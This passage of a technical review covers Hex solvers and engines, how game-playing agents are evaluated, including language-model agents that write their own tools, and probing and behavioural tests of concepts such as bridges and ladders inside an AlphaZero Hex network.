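- If Black replies at (7,6), the two stones connect and Black keeps every other link, so Black wins.
- If Black plays elsewhere, White takes (7,6) and cuts the line. White's two new stones have a bridge to (8,3) on the left and another to (6,8) on the right. The stone at (8,3) has a bridge to (9,1), which is on the left edge. The stone at (6,8) has a bridge to (5,10), which reaches the right edge through (4,11) or (5,11).

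Black has 111 legal replies to (7,5). One is a proven win and 100 are proven losses. The other ten are the cells that White's links depend on. A black stone in one of them might interfere with the links enough to save the game for Black, so each needs its own analysis. The reply (3,3) is one of the proven losses, so an agent that plays it turns a won position into a lost one, and anyone can verify this with pencil and paper.

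Some local proofs don't show who wins the game. Seymour advises a player blocking a stone from an edge to find the stone's possible routes there and look at the cells where they overlap. A block that leaves one of these routes intact provably fails, because the attacker can still connect. The move may still be correct, because the blocking stone could be useful elsewhere or the attacker's connection to that edge may not decide the game.

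Exact results also exist for whole regions of a board. Demer and Selinger study regions completely surrounded by stones, where the black stones on the boundary form three connected groups. Such a region affects the rest of the board only through which of the three groups end up joined, so its value is the same on any board. They prove that every Hex position breaks down into regions of this kind, and they have compiled a database of values. But they prove that infinitely many values are possible, so no finite database can contain them all.

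### How much of a game do proofs cover?

A program can find many of these proofs automatically. In *Hex 2017*, Hayward and Weninger report that MoHex won both the 11×11 and 13×13 tournaments, and that its engine for finding virtual connections often proves a win before an ordinary tree search would detect it. Their comments on earlier moves rely on judgement. In one game, a new program, Hexcited, had a strong position after 15 moves but missed a "promising" move, though they thought it would have struggled to win even with that move.

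Arneson and colleagues expected their solver to solve 11×11 games only from about move 35 to 45 onward. If an agent loses as Black and was already in a losing position by then, the mistake came earlier, and nobody can say which move it was.

A test that uses only provable positions will therefore favour agents that are good at finishing games. An agent could make all its mistakes in the first 30 moves and still get a perfect score. Researchers and players use strong engines to judge those early moves.

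### Beating a top player on 19×19

On 30 October 2019, a program called Mootwo played on a 19×19 board and beat the top-rated Hex player on LittleGolem, a website for turn-based board games. According to the encyclopedia article *Hex (board game)*, Mootwo was based on Polygames, an open-source project that Facebook's AI research group began with several universities. Polygames trains agents by self-play, like AlphaZero, but its networks can take a board of any size. An agent can therefore start learning on a small board and continue on a larger one.

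When a Polygames agent searches, it gives each move a in position s a score, which Cazenave and colleagues, in *Polygames*, write as

score(s,a) = Q̄(s,a) + k × P(a) × √n(s) / n(s′)

Here Q̄ is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to it, and k is a constant. The search has visited the current position n(s) times and the position after the move n(s′) times. As visits to a move increase, the second term shrinks and the search results have more influence on the choice of move. An engine's preferred move can therefore change with the number of visits, so a researcher who uses an engine as a reference needs to report that number.

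Mootwo's win is evidence of great strength, but it doesn't establish that any particular move was correct.

### How KataHex learned to play

KataHex is the engine Hex players now consult most often in online tools. Its developer, HZY, adapted it from the Go engine KataGo. The README on the ecosyste.ms page for *katagomo* describes it as probably the strongest Hex AI.

HZY and Selinger, in *KataHex 2024*, estimate that training took about six months on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. About four of those months went on the 15×15 board and one on 19×19, with only a few days on 27×27. They say they trained mostly on 15×15 because larger boards need much more computation. The work per move grows with the number of cells, n², and so does the number of moves in a game, so the computation for a self-play game grows roughly as n⁴. Larger boards usually need more search as well, which could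 raise this to n⁷. A 27×27 game therefore takes between 10 and 60 times as much computation as a 15×15 game.

KataHex's developer has a rule of thumb that a network plays well on boards up to about 1.5 times as wide as the largest it has trained on. After training on boards up to 15×15, KataHex played well on 19×19 but not on 27×27. A short period of training on 19×19 was enough for it to play well on 27×27 too. The final network trained on 27×27 and can "barely play" on 41×41. The popular 11×11 and 13×13 boards are well within its range.

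### Can KataHex replace an oracle?

HZY and Selinger report that the 2024 version is about 300 Elo stronger than the 2022 version on the 19×19 board, which corresponds to winning about 85% of games. If the two versions played each starting position twice, switching sides, the older one must have lost at least 70% of the games it started from a winning position. Anyone who used the 2022 version to mark moves on that board would have relied on an engine that was far from perfect, and a future version may expose similar weaknesses in the current one.

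The only specific failure they describe happened during training. After adding a feature that limits the number of moves in a game, the developer trained the network further on three board sizes. The last run, on 27×27, failed because the win rates became "weird", and the developer still doesn't know why. They list no individual positions that KataHex misjudges. Researchers could look for such positions on the 9×9 board, where the true value of every opening is known, but an engine's error rate there might not match its error rate on 13×13.

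Players use KataHex's estimates mainly to study openings. Seymour classifies openings as weak, strong or fair, and fair openings are best under the swap rule. *Hex Opening Explorer* starts from openings that players consider fair, and its estimates come from KataHex's network without search.

But under perfect play every opening either wins or loses, so none is fair. A network's estimate of 50% doesn't indicate which. Even with well-calibrated estimates, where positions rated 55% win 55% of the time, calling all of those positions wins would be wrong 45% of the time. The engine is therefore least useful as a substitute for an oracle on the openings players most want to study.

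The estimates are more useful for finding large mistakes than small ones. If a move takes an agent's estimated chance of winning from 95% to 5%, that move probably lost the game. A drop from 55% to 45% is very weak evidence of a mistake. A researcher could count only the large drops, but would then miss mistakes in close positions. Agreement with KataHex is also weaker evidence of good play if the agent learned in a similar way, because the two may make the same mistakes.

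Engine estimates can also suggest answers that nobody can yet prove. *Analysis of the length of optimal games of Hex game* studies how long a game lasts if the winner tries to finish quickly and the loser tries to hold out. KataHex's games suggest about 0.45n² moves on an n×n board, or about 54 on 11×11 and 76 on 13×13. If that is right, Arneson and colleagues' solver could check roughly the last 10 to 20 moves of such a game on 11×11.

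### When the reference wins every game

An engine can also be too strong to be a useful opponent. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise game-playing programs. Each program combined a search method meant to work in any game with heuristics, or rules of thumb, for a particular game. The system tested each change by playing games and built on the versions that did best.

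For 13×13 Hex, they compared four kinds of agent with KataHex:

- a small neural network without search
- the heuristics without search
- the network with the new search method
- the heuristics with the new search method

They repeated the program development five times and gave the searching agents between 100 and 1,600 simulations per move. KataHex played with 1, 20 or 200 visits per move. With one visit, it relies on its network without looking ahead.

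All four kinds of agent scored 0% at every level. The table gives the searching agents' average scores, with 9×9 Go results for comparison. The scores against KataHex and KataGo are for their one-visit settings.

| Simulations per move | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex: network with search v. KataHex | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hex: heuristics with search v. KataHex | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
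| Hex: network with search v. network alone | 81.1% | 88.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Hex: heuristics with search v. heuristics alone | 57.3% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 81.0% | 97.1% |
| Go: heuristics with search v. KataGo | 1.2% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Search with 1,600 simulations raised the network's Elo rating by roughly 900 points and the heuristics' by roughly 600. The heuristics beat the network in every game, whether both used search or neither did. None of these differences appeared in the scores against KataHex.

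Under the Elo formula, an agent 1,200 points weaker than KataHex should win about one game in 1,000, and an agent 2,000 points weaker about one in 100,000, so both will probably score zero in a 100-game match. A score of zero in 100 independent games suggests a gap of at least 600 points, but it sets no upper limit. Even that minimum may be too high, because programs with no randomness can repeat the same game.

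Li and colleagues conclude that general-purpose search can't match a specialised network at planning connections. Their result supports this for the agents they tested, but they deliberately used small networks, which they note weren't comparable to a full AlphaZero agent.

They avoided the problem of an unbeatable opponent while developing the programs. To score a new search method, they compared its average result, F(new), with that of a standard search using the same heuristics:

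amplification = (F(new) − F(standard)) / (F(max) − F(standard))

F(max) is the best possible result. If both methods lose every game, the amplification is zero even if one is much better than the other. The system therefore started with basic opponents and replaced them with its own best programs as the candidates improved.

Weakening the reference engine doesn't always help. KataHex won every game even with a single visit. In 9×9 Go, KataGo was no easier to beat with one visit than with 200. The heuristics, using 1,600 simulations, scored 11.6% against the 200-visit version.

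Giving the weaker player extra stones may work better. *A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015) gives an explicit winning strategy on an n×n board for a first player who may place ⌈(n+1)/6⌉ stones on the first move, which is two stones on 11×11 and three on 13×13. A researcher could vary the number of extra stones until an agent won about half its games against KataHex, and use that number to compare agents that would otherwise lose every game.

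### Language-model agents that write their own tools

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on language models improve with practice when the models themselves don't change. The agents played opponents they could sometimes beat. After each of 20 rounds of training games, the model used the results to revise a collection of notes and Python programs that the agent could use in later games.

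Each Hex game started on a 6×6 board with 10 or 11 stones already in place and the agent to move. The opponent used alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips lines that cannot affect its choice. It examined between 10,000 and one million positions per move in the ordinary games and 10 million in a harder test. The agent could run code and try moves on a separate analysis board but had no internet access.

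GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 40% to 77.5% against the ordinary opponents, in games that it couldn't review afterwards. In the harder test, it rose from 9 wins in 32 games (28.1%) to 25 in 32 (78.1%). Claude Opus 4.8 also improved substantially at Hex, although it got worse at Go.

Some of the improvement may have come from using model calls more efficiently. The agents had at most 32 model calls per game, and Singh and colleagues counted an unfinished game as a loss. An agent that learned to make several moves with one call could therefore raise its score without choosing better moves.

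The final scores also don't show how close the agent came to perfect play. If every starting position was a win for the agent, a score of 78% means it lost more than a fifth of the games it could have won. If only half were wins, it won many games because the opponent made mistakes. If 78% were wins and the opponent played perfectly, the agent won every game it could have. Solving 6×6 positions with 10 or 11 stones should be easy and would distinguish these cases.

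### What if the agent can solve the board?

Singh and colleagues describe agents that wrote their own chess engines. GPT-5.6 Sol chose each move itself at first, but by the 18th round its engine was choosing every move. An agent could do the same in Hex, and would gain more from it, because a program can solve a 6×6 board completely. Hayward and colleagues' solver needed fewer than 2,000 positions to solve one 6×6 opening. Singh and colleagues let each piece of code run for up to four minutes, and their games started with almost a third of the board already full.

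If an agent plays perfectly by running a solver, its score shows that it can write or find a correct program and use it at the right time, but not that the language model can recognise a bridge or a dead cell. An agent with the right program can still make mistakes. Singh and colleagues examined the agents' mistakes in Hex and found that some weren't covered by any saved tool or note, some were covered by one that the agent ignored, and some happened even though the agent used the relevant tool or note.

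One advantage of such programs is that researchers can read them. In one of Li and colleagues' five runs, an agent that added a search of 100 simulations to the Hex heuristics won only 11.5% of its games against the heuristics alone. The code showed that this happened because the search measured how many more stones a player needed to connect but ignored a preference for central cells that the heuristics used to break ties. With 1,600 simulations, the search looked far enough ahead to find bridges and forks, and the agent won every game.

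If researchers can solve a board exactly, an agent that can run code may be able to solve it too. The 8×8 board may already be too small to prevent this, since Randall and colleagues' program solved it from the empty board in under four minutes. An agent with internet access might not even need to write a solver, because it could download Benzene, the open-source project that includes MoHex. A 9×9 board would make a solver less useful, because researchers can spend days working out the right answers in advance while the agent has only minutes per move. Testing agents with and without code would show how much of their skill comes from the programs they run.

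## Does a trained network encode the players' concepts?

An AlphaZero network stores what it has learned in unlabelled weights, so researchers can't read it directly. Lovering and colleagues looked for the players' named patterns inside one such network using probing, a technique from research on language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a given board.

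### The agent and the nine concepts

The main 9×9 agent's network has 8 layers of 512 neurons. Jones had saved 20 checkpoints during training, so Lovering and colleagues could compare the network at different stages. They repeated the analysis on three of Jones's other networks, one with 8 layers of 256 neurons, one with 4 layers of 512 and one with 2 layers of 1,024.

The nine concepts fall into four groups:

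- **Internal:** the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span, which join stones anywhere on the board
- **Edge:** two templates that guarantee a link to an edge, treated as one concept
- **Ladder:** the bottleneck, which starts a ladder, and the ladder escape, which lets the attacker win one
- **Negative:** dead cells and captured cells, where there is no point in playing

Lovering and colleagues distinguish two versions of a concept, because a pattern can matter at once or only later in the game. A concept is short-term if using it is enough to win, usually because chains of stones already join the pattern to its owner's edges. Otherwise it is long-term.

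For example, black stones at (4,5) and (6,4) form a bridge through (5,4) and (5,5). The bridge is long-term if nothing else is connected to these stones. It is short-term if Black also has stones at (1,5), (2,5) and (3,5) above and (7,4), (8,4) and (9,4) below, because joining the two bridge stones then completes a chain from top to bottom.

### Making the boards

The researchers generated about 2,500 boards for each concept, using about 2,000 to train the probe and 500 to test it. Some boards contained the pattern at a random location, among other stones. To make boards without the pattern, the researchers scattered its stones. This kept the number of stones the same, so a probe can't succeed just by counting them.

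The researchers also varied which colour owned the pattern, whether the opponent had intruded on it, whose turn it was, and whether chains joined it to the edges. Only the connection to the edges made a significant difference to the results.

### What a linear probe can find

Lovering and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer. If h₁, …, h₅₁₂ are a layer's activations for some board, the probe calculates

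score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

and answers that the concept is present if the score is positive. Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b, while the network itself stays fixed.

A more powerful classifier might learn the concept from the raw stone positions, but a linear probe can't do this for a bridge. A bridge can appear almost anywhere, so a stone on any one cell is weak evidence of whether the board contains one. A weighted sum of separate cells can't capture the combination of two stones and the two empty cells between them. If the probe succeeds, the network must already have combined the cells into features the probe can use.

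Even a network with random weights combines cells, and some of those combinations will help a probe by chance. The probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

Lovering and colleagues trained a control probe on shuffled boards. They rearranged the contents of the cells in the same way on every board. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but its stones no longer form Hex patterns. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus the control's.

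The accuracies in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Concept | Accuracy on real boards | Accuracy on shuffled boards | Selectivity | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 21/35 = 60% |
| Bottleneck | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 3/5 = 60% |

Accuracy is higher for the bottleneck, but it falls very little after the shuffling, so most of it has nothing to do with recognising a Hex pattern. Lovering and colleagues did find that probes detect ladder patterns easily, and they suggest this may be because ladders lie along the edges and have fewer possible configurations.

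On a 9×9 board, a bridge that spans three rows and two columns fits in 7 × 8 = 56 places. A pattern three columns wide that must sit against the bottom edge fits in only seven. Scattering its stones also moves most of them away from the edge, so a probe could do well just by counting the stones near the bottom. Shuffling doesn't remove this shortcut, because it moves the cells near the edge to the same new places every time.

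Selectivity can also mislead, because a more accurate control leaves the probe less room to improve. When the control is right 95% of the time, even a perfect probe can gain only five points. The last column of the table divides the gain by the largest gain possible, and the two invented concepts are equal on that measure. Low selectivity for a ladder pattern may therefore mean only that the test was too easy, and the network may still encode the pattern.

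*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probe scores with both a floor and a ceiling, and gives an example from Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs. A common experiment tests whether a language model trained on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board. A baseline that recorded where discs had been placed but ignored the flips identified the contents of a square 76% of the time. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", the baseline scored 80%. The study concluded that disc placement could explain what a linear probe reads with the black and white labels, but with "mine" and "theirs" the probe recovered information that depended on the flips.

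### What the control shows about training

The shuffled control works especially well for the networks that Jones trained, because they have no built-in information about which cells touch. Before training, their weights are random, so shuffling the cells is equivalent to drawing new random weights. Probes should therefore do equally well on real and shuffled boards on average, giving a selectivity of about zero. Any selectivity well above that must come from training. This reasoning would fail for a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board even before training.

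Lovering and colleagues found that the trained network encoded both long-term and short-term concepts with high selectivity. This is good evidence that the network learned information about the patterns through self-play, even though nobody had given it their names or examples.

Training could also raise selectivity by lowering accuracy on the shuffled control boards. These boards differ greatly from the positions that arise in self-play, so the network may learn to represent them poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on real boards also improved as the agents' Elo ratings rose.

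The network encoded dead and captured cells less well than the other concepts. This may be because it has less use for them, since a player can waste a move in many won positions and still win. Less reliable labels could also explain the result. Local patterns miss some dead cells, so a board labelled as having none may contain one, and even a perfect detector would then appear to make mistakes.

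### Different layers for different versions of a pattern

Probes detect short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. A bridge that already joins two halves of a winning chain is therefore easiest to detect near the network's output, while the same bridge on its own is easiest to detect earlier. Lovering and colleagues found a similar pattern in the three other networks, though a network with two layers has no clear middle.

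One plausible explanation is that the final layers have to produce the policy and the value, so they keep what affects the next move and the result and may lose other details. A short-term pattern decides the game, while an isolated one may not matter for many moves. Lovering and colleagues compare their finding with research on language models, where information about grammar tends to peak in the middle layers and task-specific information is concentrated in the upper ones.

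The second explanation is that short-term patterns take more steps to recognise. The network has to identify the bridge and trace the chains that join it to the edges, and each layer can build on the one before. If this is right, longer or more winding chains should move the best layer closer to the output. If only the first explanation is right, the length of the chains shouldn't matter much. The experiment didn't vary the chains in this way.

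A probe on the final layers could also tell boards with a bridge from boards with its stones scattered by using the network's estimate of who is winning, without any information about bridges. That would make the result less interesting. A player with an unbroken bridge joined to both edges has already won in theory, and scattering the bridge's stones will often undo the win. To rule out this explanation, a researcher could use only boards that the same player wins, some through a bridge and others through another connection.

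The layer result also depends on how the researchers chose the best layer. In their plots, they counted the layers where probes had the highest accuracy, which may not be the layers with the highest selectivity. Suppose a probe scores 84% in layer 4, where the control scores 70%, and 82% in layer 6, where the control scores 60%. Layer 4 would be counted as the best layer, although selectivity is 22 points in layer 6 and only 14 in layer 4.

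Small differences between layers may also be noise. With 500 test boards, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Lovering and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and saw the pattern across several concepts and networks, so noise is unlikely to explain the overall trend, but it could easily change which layer scores highest for a single concept.

### How the network learned which cells touch

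The network receives the board as a flat list of cells. Nothing in this list indicates that (5,5) touches (5,6) but not (1,1). A person given the same list without a diagram would have to work out the shape of the board from the results of games.

To find out whether the network had done this, Lovering and colleagues examined the weights of its first layer. Each cell has its own list of weights there, which determine how strongly a stone on that cell affects each neuron. They measured the similarity of two cells by the dot product of their lists:

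similarity(i, j) = eᵢ · eⱼ

The dot product is large when stones on the two cells affect the same neurons in the same direction. For each cell, the researchers ranked the other cells by similarity and compared the ranking with distances on the board.

By the 15th of the 20 checkpoints, the most similar cells were nearly always adjacent on a real Hex board. The map from the final checkpoint was also close to the real board, with some differences along the top and bottom edges. These may not be errors, because an edge joins all the stones of its owner's colour that touch it, so two cells far apart on the same edge can be closely related in the game.

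The researchers summarised each ranking with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for putting close cells near the top. If the cell in place k of the ranking has relevance relₖ, then

DCG = Σ relₖ / log₂(k + 1)

and NDCG is the DCG divided by its highest possible value, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

The plotted NDCG scores lie between roughly 0.92 and 0.98, but NDCG can be high even for a poor ranking. If three cells have relevance 3, 2 and 1, the correct order has a DCG of 4.76 and the reverse order 3.76, so the worst possible ranking still has an NDCG of 0.79. The size of the scores is therefore less informative than their rise, which began about halfway through training, and the close match between the learned neighbours and the real ones.

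Neighbouring cells might have similar weights only because they often hold stones of the same colour and play similar roles in a game, so the similarity doesn't prove that the network has a rule for which cells are connected. But the information in the weights about which cells are neighbours must have come from self-play, because the network had no other source for it. A graph network couldn't provide the same evidence, because it receives the connections between cells as input.

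### How artificial boards limit the result

The generated boards let the researchers control exactly what each position contained, but they differ from positions in real games. Bridges show the problem clearly because they are so common. An empty 9×9 board has 176 places for a black bridge. If 15 black and 15 white stones are placed at random, each place has about a 1.3% chance of holding a bridge, so the board contains more than two black bridges on average.

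Unless a researcher removes these accidental bridges, many boards labelled as having no bridge will contain one. Removing them fixes the labels but makes the boards without a bridge less like ordinary positions. Either way, a probe that works on generated boards might do worse on boards from real games. Testing the same probe on positions from self-play would help show whether it does.

A yes-or-no answer for the whole board also leaves out where the pattern is. A player who knows only that there is a bridge somewhere on the board doesn't know where to reply when the opponent intrudes. The Othello experiments test for more detail by using a separate probe for each square. A Hex researcher could similarly train a probe for each pair of cells that can form a bridge.

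A linear probe can also miss a concept that is present in a layer if no weighted sum of the activations picks it out. The weaker results for dead and captured cells therefore don't show that the network lacks these concepts.

### Can the network use what the probe reads?

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, distinguishes correlational from causal evidence about a network's internal representations. Correlational evidence shows that some internal quantity changes with a property of interest, while causal evidence shows that changing only this quantity changes the output as expected. A probe provides only correlational evidence. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, so their probes don't show that the network relies on the information they found.

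A network can contain information that has no effect on its moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports an example from a language model trained to play a board game with X and O pieces. The model's activations clearly encoded whose turn it was. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for X's turn and O's turn, and added multiples of it to the activations at six layers. The model never switched from one player's move to the other's, however large the change. Large enough random changes did disrupt the output, so changes at these layers were reaching the rest of the network.

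Other representations do affect behaviour. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a method in which researchers find a representation with a probe, then change it to see whether the network depends on it. One example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Probes could predict some of the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing the representations found by the probes changed the network's behaviour.

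The method would be easy to apply to a bridge in Hex. Suppose White has just intruded on a bridge that Black must complete to win. A researcher could run the network up to the layer where the bridge probe works best and replace the activations h with

h′ = h − ((w·h + b) / (w·w)) w

This sets the probe's score to exactly zero with the smallest possible change to the activations. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If it relies on the information the probe detects, the policy should give a lower probability to the move that completes the bridge. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

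The experiment should measure the policy before any search, because search might find the winning move even if the network no longer recognised the bridge. Finding no effect wouldn't show that the network doesn't encode the bridge, since it might encode it in more than one way. A single intervention may also have side effects that look like evidence, which is why *The Weight of Silence* applies six different ones.

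### Later studies of Hex networks

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined a different kind of network on the 19×19 board. It has both convolutional residual blocks and Transformer blocks, which can combine information from any two cells, however far apart. Trained with a version of AlphaZero, the network won 58.0% of its games against MoHex, compared with 50.4% for a network with only residual blocks.

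In a Transformer block, each cell gives every other cell an attention weight, which determines how much information it takes from that cell. Ju and colleagues mapped these weights for two Hex positions. In the first, the weights were high on the black stones needed for a winning chain across the board, but not on other black stones. In the second, they were high on virtual connections.

The maps suggest that the network picks out long-distance connections, but they are weaker evidence than the probes. The network has three Transformer blocks with four sets of attention weights each, and every set gives one map for each of the 361 cells. A single position therefore has 4,332 maps, and some may resemble a Hex concept by chance. Ju and colleagues show one map for each position, with no shuffled control and no count of how often such maps appear. They also didn't test whether changing the attention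 weights would change the network's moves.

Their study does include a probe, but only for ladders in Go, where a ladder is a long chase that ends in the capture or escape of a group of stones. They added a small output to each trained network and trained only that output to predict whether the group would escape. Half of the ladders in their data ended in escape. The predictions were right 80.0% of the time with the mixed network and 59.2% with the residual one. Unsure predictions counted as wrong, so the residual network's lower score doesn't mean that it had learned almost nothing.

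A similar test would improve on the ladder probes in Hex. The probe would predict whether the attacker reaches the edge, rather than whether the board contains a ladder pattern. A researcher could use pairs of boards with the same bottleneck, in which moving one distant stone changes whether the attacker gets there. They could also balance the set so that the number of stones near the edge did not predict the outcome.

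Another approach is to train a model that people can read directly. *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine* learned logical rules from past games on 6×6 boards. Each rule lists cells where stones must be present or absent for a position to be strong. With 2 to 22 moves played, the rules predicted the winner with an average accuracy of 92.1%, higher than that of the neural networks and other methods compared. A researcher can check such a rule against a known template without a probe, but the rules can't show what a separately trained AlphaZero network has learned.

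## Does the agent use the concepts when it plays?

A probe can find evidence that a network represents a bridge even if the network never uses it to choose moves. Lovering and colleagues therefore also ran behavioural tests, in which an agent faces a constructed position and passes only if it makes, or avoids, particular moves. They adapted the idea from language-model research, which uses simple sentences to test whether a model can handle something specific, such as negation.

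### How to build a bridge test

Seven of the nine concepts, all but dead and captured cells, help a player to make or stop a connection. A test for one of the seven consists of a board, one or more forcing moves by the opponent, and the reply that the agent should make to each. On the 9×9 board, a researcher could build a bridge test like this:

1. Put the pattern somewhere on the board. Here, black stones at (4,4) and (5,5) form a bridge through (4,5) and (5,4).
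2. Join the pattern to Black's edges, with stones at (1,4), (2,4) and (3,4) above and at (6,5), (7,5), (8,5) and (9,5) below.
3. Bring White up to the bridge from both sides, with stones at (5,1), (5,2) and (5,3) on the left and at (4,6), (4,7), (4,8) and (4,9) on the right. White now needs only (4,5) and (5,4) to win.
4. Add stones to make the position legal. Black has nine stones and White has seven, but White should have eight if it is White's turn. Another white stone at (9,1) corrects the count without affecting either connection.

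White then intrudes at (4,5). If Black replies at (5,4), the two black chains join and Black wins. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes (5,4) and wins. Only one of the 63 empty cells is a correct reply, so a player choosing at random would find it less than 2% of the time.

Without White's chains, Black might ignore the intrusion and win some other way, so an unexpected reply wouldn't always be a mistake. In their supplement, Lovering and colleagues report results for five of the patterns without these chains, and the pass rates were lower. They attribute the drop to the agent taking longer routes to a win. Solving the position after each unexpected reply would show how often that was the reason.

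### What the agents learned to do

The researchers generated 100 boards for each concept, ran the tests with three random seeds and repeated them at each saved checkpoint. By the end of training, the main agent could use all seven patterns to win. The other three agents also learned to use them.

The test boards don't look like normal games, because strong players rarely fill in a solid chain when a series of bridges would do. So the agent is unlikely to have memorised the answers from self-play. Even so, Lovering and colleagues treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent has a concept.

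Lovering and colleagues scored both the agent's search and its policy network without search. Pass rates began to improve about halfway through training, and the search's rate rose before the policy's. Even earlier, the search began to rate the correct move more than one standard deviation above the average move on more boards. That threshold is easy to meet, since about ten of 63 moves would exceed it if the ratings followed a normal distribution. They suggest that the network first picks up "pre-conceptual" information, which for the bridge becomes usable about 60% of the way through training.

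### Does search find a concept before the network learns it?

Test performance also began to rise before probe accuracy did, except for the two ladder patterns, which probes detect easily. Both measures levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues infer from the order of the rises that search finds a concept first and the network then learns it.

AlphaZero's training loss can teach the policy moves that the search finds. Suppose the policy gives (5,4) a low probability in the bridge test, but the search tries the move, finds that it wins and visits it often. Training then pushes the policy towards (5,4). After enough similar positions, the policy chooses the move without any search.

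However, the search procedure is the same at every checkpoint and only the network changes, so any lasting improvement in the search's pass rate must come from the network. Its policy may have started to give the correct move enough probability for the search to try it, or its value estimates may have improved. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in principle represent a concept through its value estimates before search used it. A more cautious reading is that search could use the network's partial information before the policy could choose the right move alone.

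That partial information doesn't seem to be a map of the board, because the network's record of which cells are neighbours began to improve only after test performance did.

The comparison with the probes has another weakness. Lovering and colleagues counted an improvement as starting at the first 5% increase over the baseline. Suppose a test score rises from 2% to 100% while a probe's accuracy rises from 65% to 90%, both at a steady rate over the same period. A gain of five points is about a twentieth of the test's rise but a fifth of the probe's, so the test score appears to start improving first. The same happens if the 5% is relative to the baseline. The comparison between the search and the policy avoids this problem because it uses the same test for both.

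Even a clear order wouldn't show causation, because better value estimates could improve both the agent's moves and the probe's accuracy. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown the agent misuses a concept on the same boards where the network fails to recognise it. A researcher could check this by running the probe on every test board and comparing its errors with the agent's.

A stronger test would use the value networks that Boige and colleagues trained without tree search. If those networks also encoded the bridge and led to the right reply, that would show an agent can learn the concept without tree search.

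### Is every connecting test really about blocking?

Lovering and colleagues raise the main objection to their own tests. White is about to complete a winning chain in all of them, so an agent might pass by following the general rule of taking the last cell its opponent needs to win. In the bridge test above, an agent following this rule would play (5,4) even if it didn't recognise the bridge. So would an agent that completes its own chain whenever it can.

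They reply that pass rates differ between concepts, which suggests that the pattern matters, though they admit that the differences are small. They add that the agent would still have to use the concept to help stop White's chain.

The differences in pass rates are weak evidence because they could have other causes. For example, a bridge test needs one correct reply, but a ladder test can need several in a row. An agent that finds each reply 95% of the time will find four in a row only about 81% of the time. Playing (5,4) does stop White's chain, because it completes the bridge, but the agent could choose that move for another reason.

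Control boards would help show whether the bridge test measures more than blocking. On these boards, White could have a complete row except for one cell, with Black's stones scattered so that none of the named patterns surrounds the gap. If the agent learned to fill this gap at the same checkpoint as it learned to complete a bridge, the bridge test would probably be measuring only how well it blocks. If it learned to fill the gap much earlier, the bridge test would be measuring more than that.

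Researchers could also use positions where White's win is further away. In the 11×11 position analysed earlier, White intrudes at (7,5) and Black has a proven winning reply at (7,6). White would need at least six more stones to complete a chain, so Black couldn't find this reply by looking for a single missing cell. A solver could confirm that a similar position on the 9×9 board has only one winning reply. Again, it would be best to test the policy without search.

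### How the agent handles dead and captured cells

Tests for dead and captured cells have no forcing moves. The agent starts from a board that contains such a cell, plays both sides until the game ends, and fails the test if it ever plays in the cell. At the end of training, the agent still failed about 25% of these tests.

A single slip in a game counts as a failure, so the agent may make this kind of move only rarely. If it had a 1% chance of filling the cell on each move, it would fail about 26% of games that lasted another 30 moves. A random player that filled 30 of 50 empty cells before the game ended would fill any particular one 60% of the time.

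Some failures on captured cells may not be bad moves. Seymour tells players to "never play" in an empty dead cell, but makes an exception for captured cells because the winner may have to fill some of them to complete a chain if the loser refuses to concede. Self-play games continue until one side completes a chain. If Black's chain reaches the bottom through a stone on the second row, the last black stone has to go in one of the two captured cells below it.

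The agent also plays White in these games. If White plays in one of a pair of cells that Black has captured, Black's correct reply may be to fill the other. A fair test would exclude such replies and moves that complete a winning chain. Moves in dead cells don't need these exceptions, because no player ever needs a dead cell to win.

### Why the agent takes longer to win than it needs to

Lovering and colleagues describe two positions in which the agent delays a win. In one, which they made by hand, Black can end the game at once or play a bridge and win on the next turn. They ran the agent's search 100 times, and in most runs the search gave the bridge a higher probability than the winning move.

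The other position comes from self-play. Black needs to complete three bridges to win, one to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge. A move in any of the six cells of these bridges brings the end closer, but the agent sometimes plays elsewhere, which achieves nothing. The researchers continued the game from this position 100 times, and the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of them.

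They trace this behaviour to the training loss. The result z is +1 whether a win takes three moves or thirty, so the term (z − v)² pushes the value estimate v towards 1 in every position that the agent reliably wins. In the position with three bridges, most moves had values above 0.98, meaning a chance of winning above 99%. These values gave the search little basis for favouring a move that completed a bridge, and the policy learns to copy the search's lack of preference.

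*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes the same problem in AlphaZero agents generally. They often make clearly suboptimal moves once a win is assured, because those moves don't affect the reward. MoHex avoids this in the hand-made position because its programmers hard-coded it to complete the winning chain.

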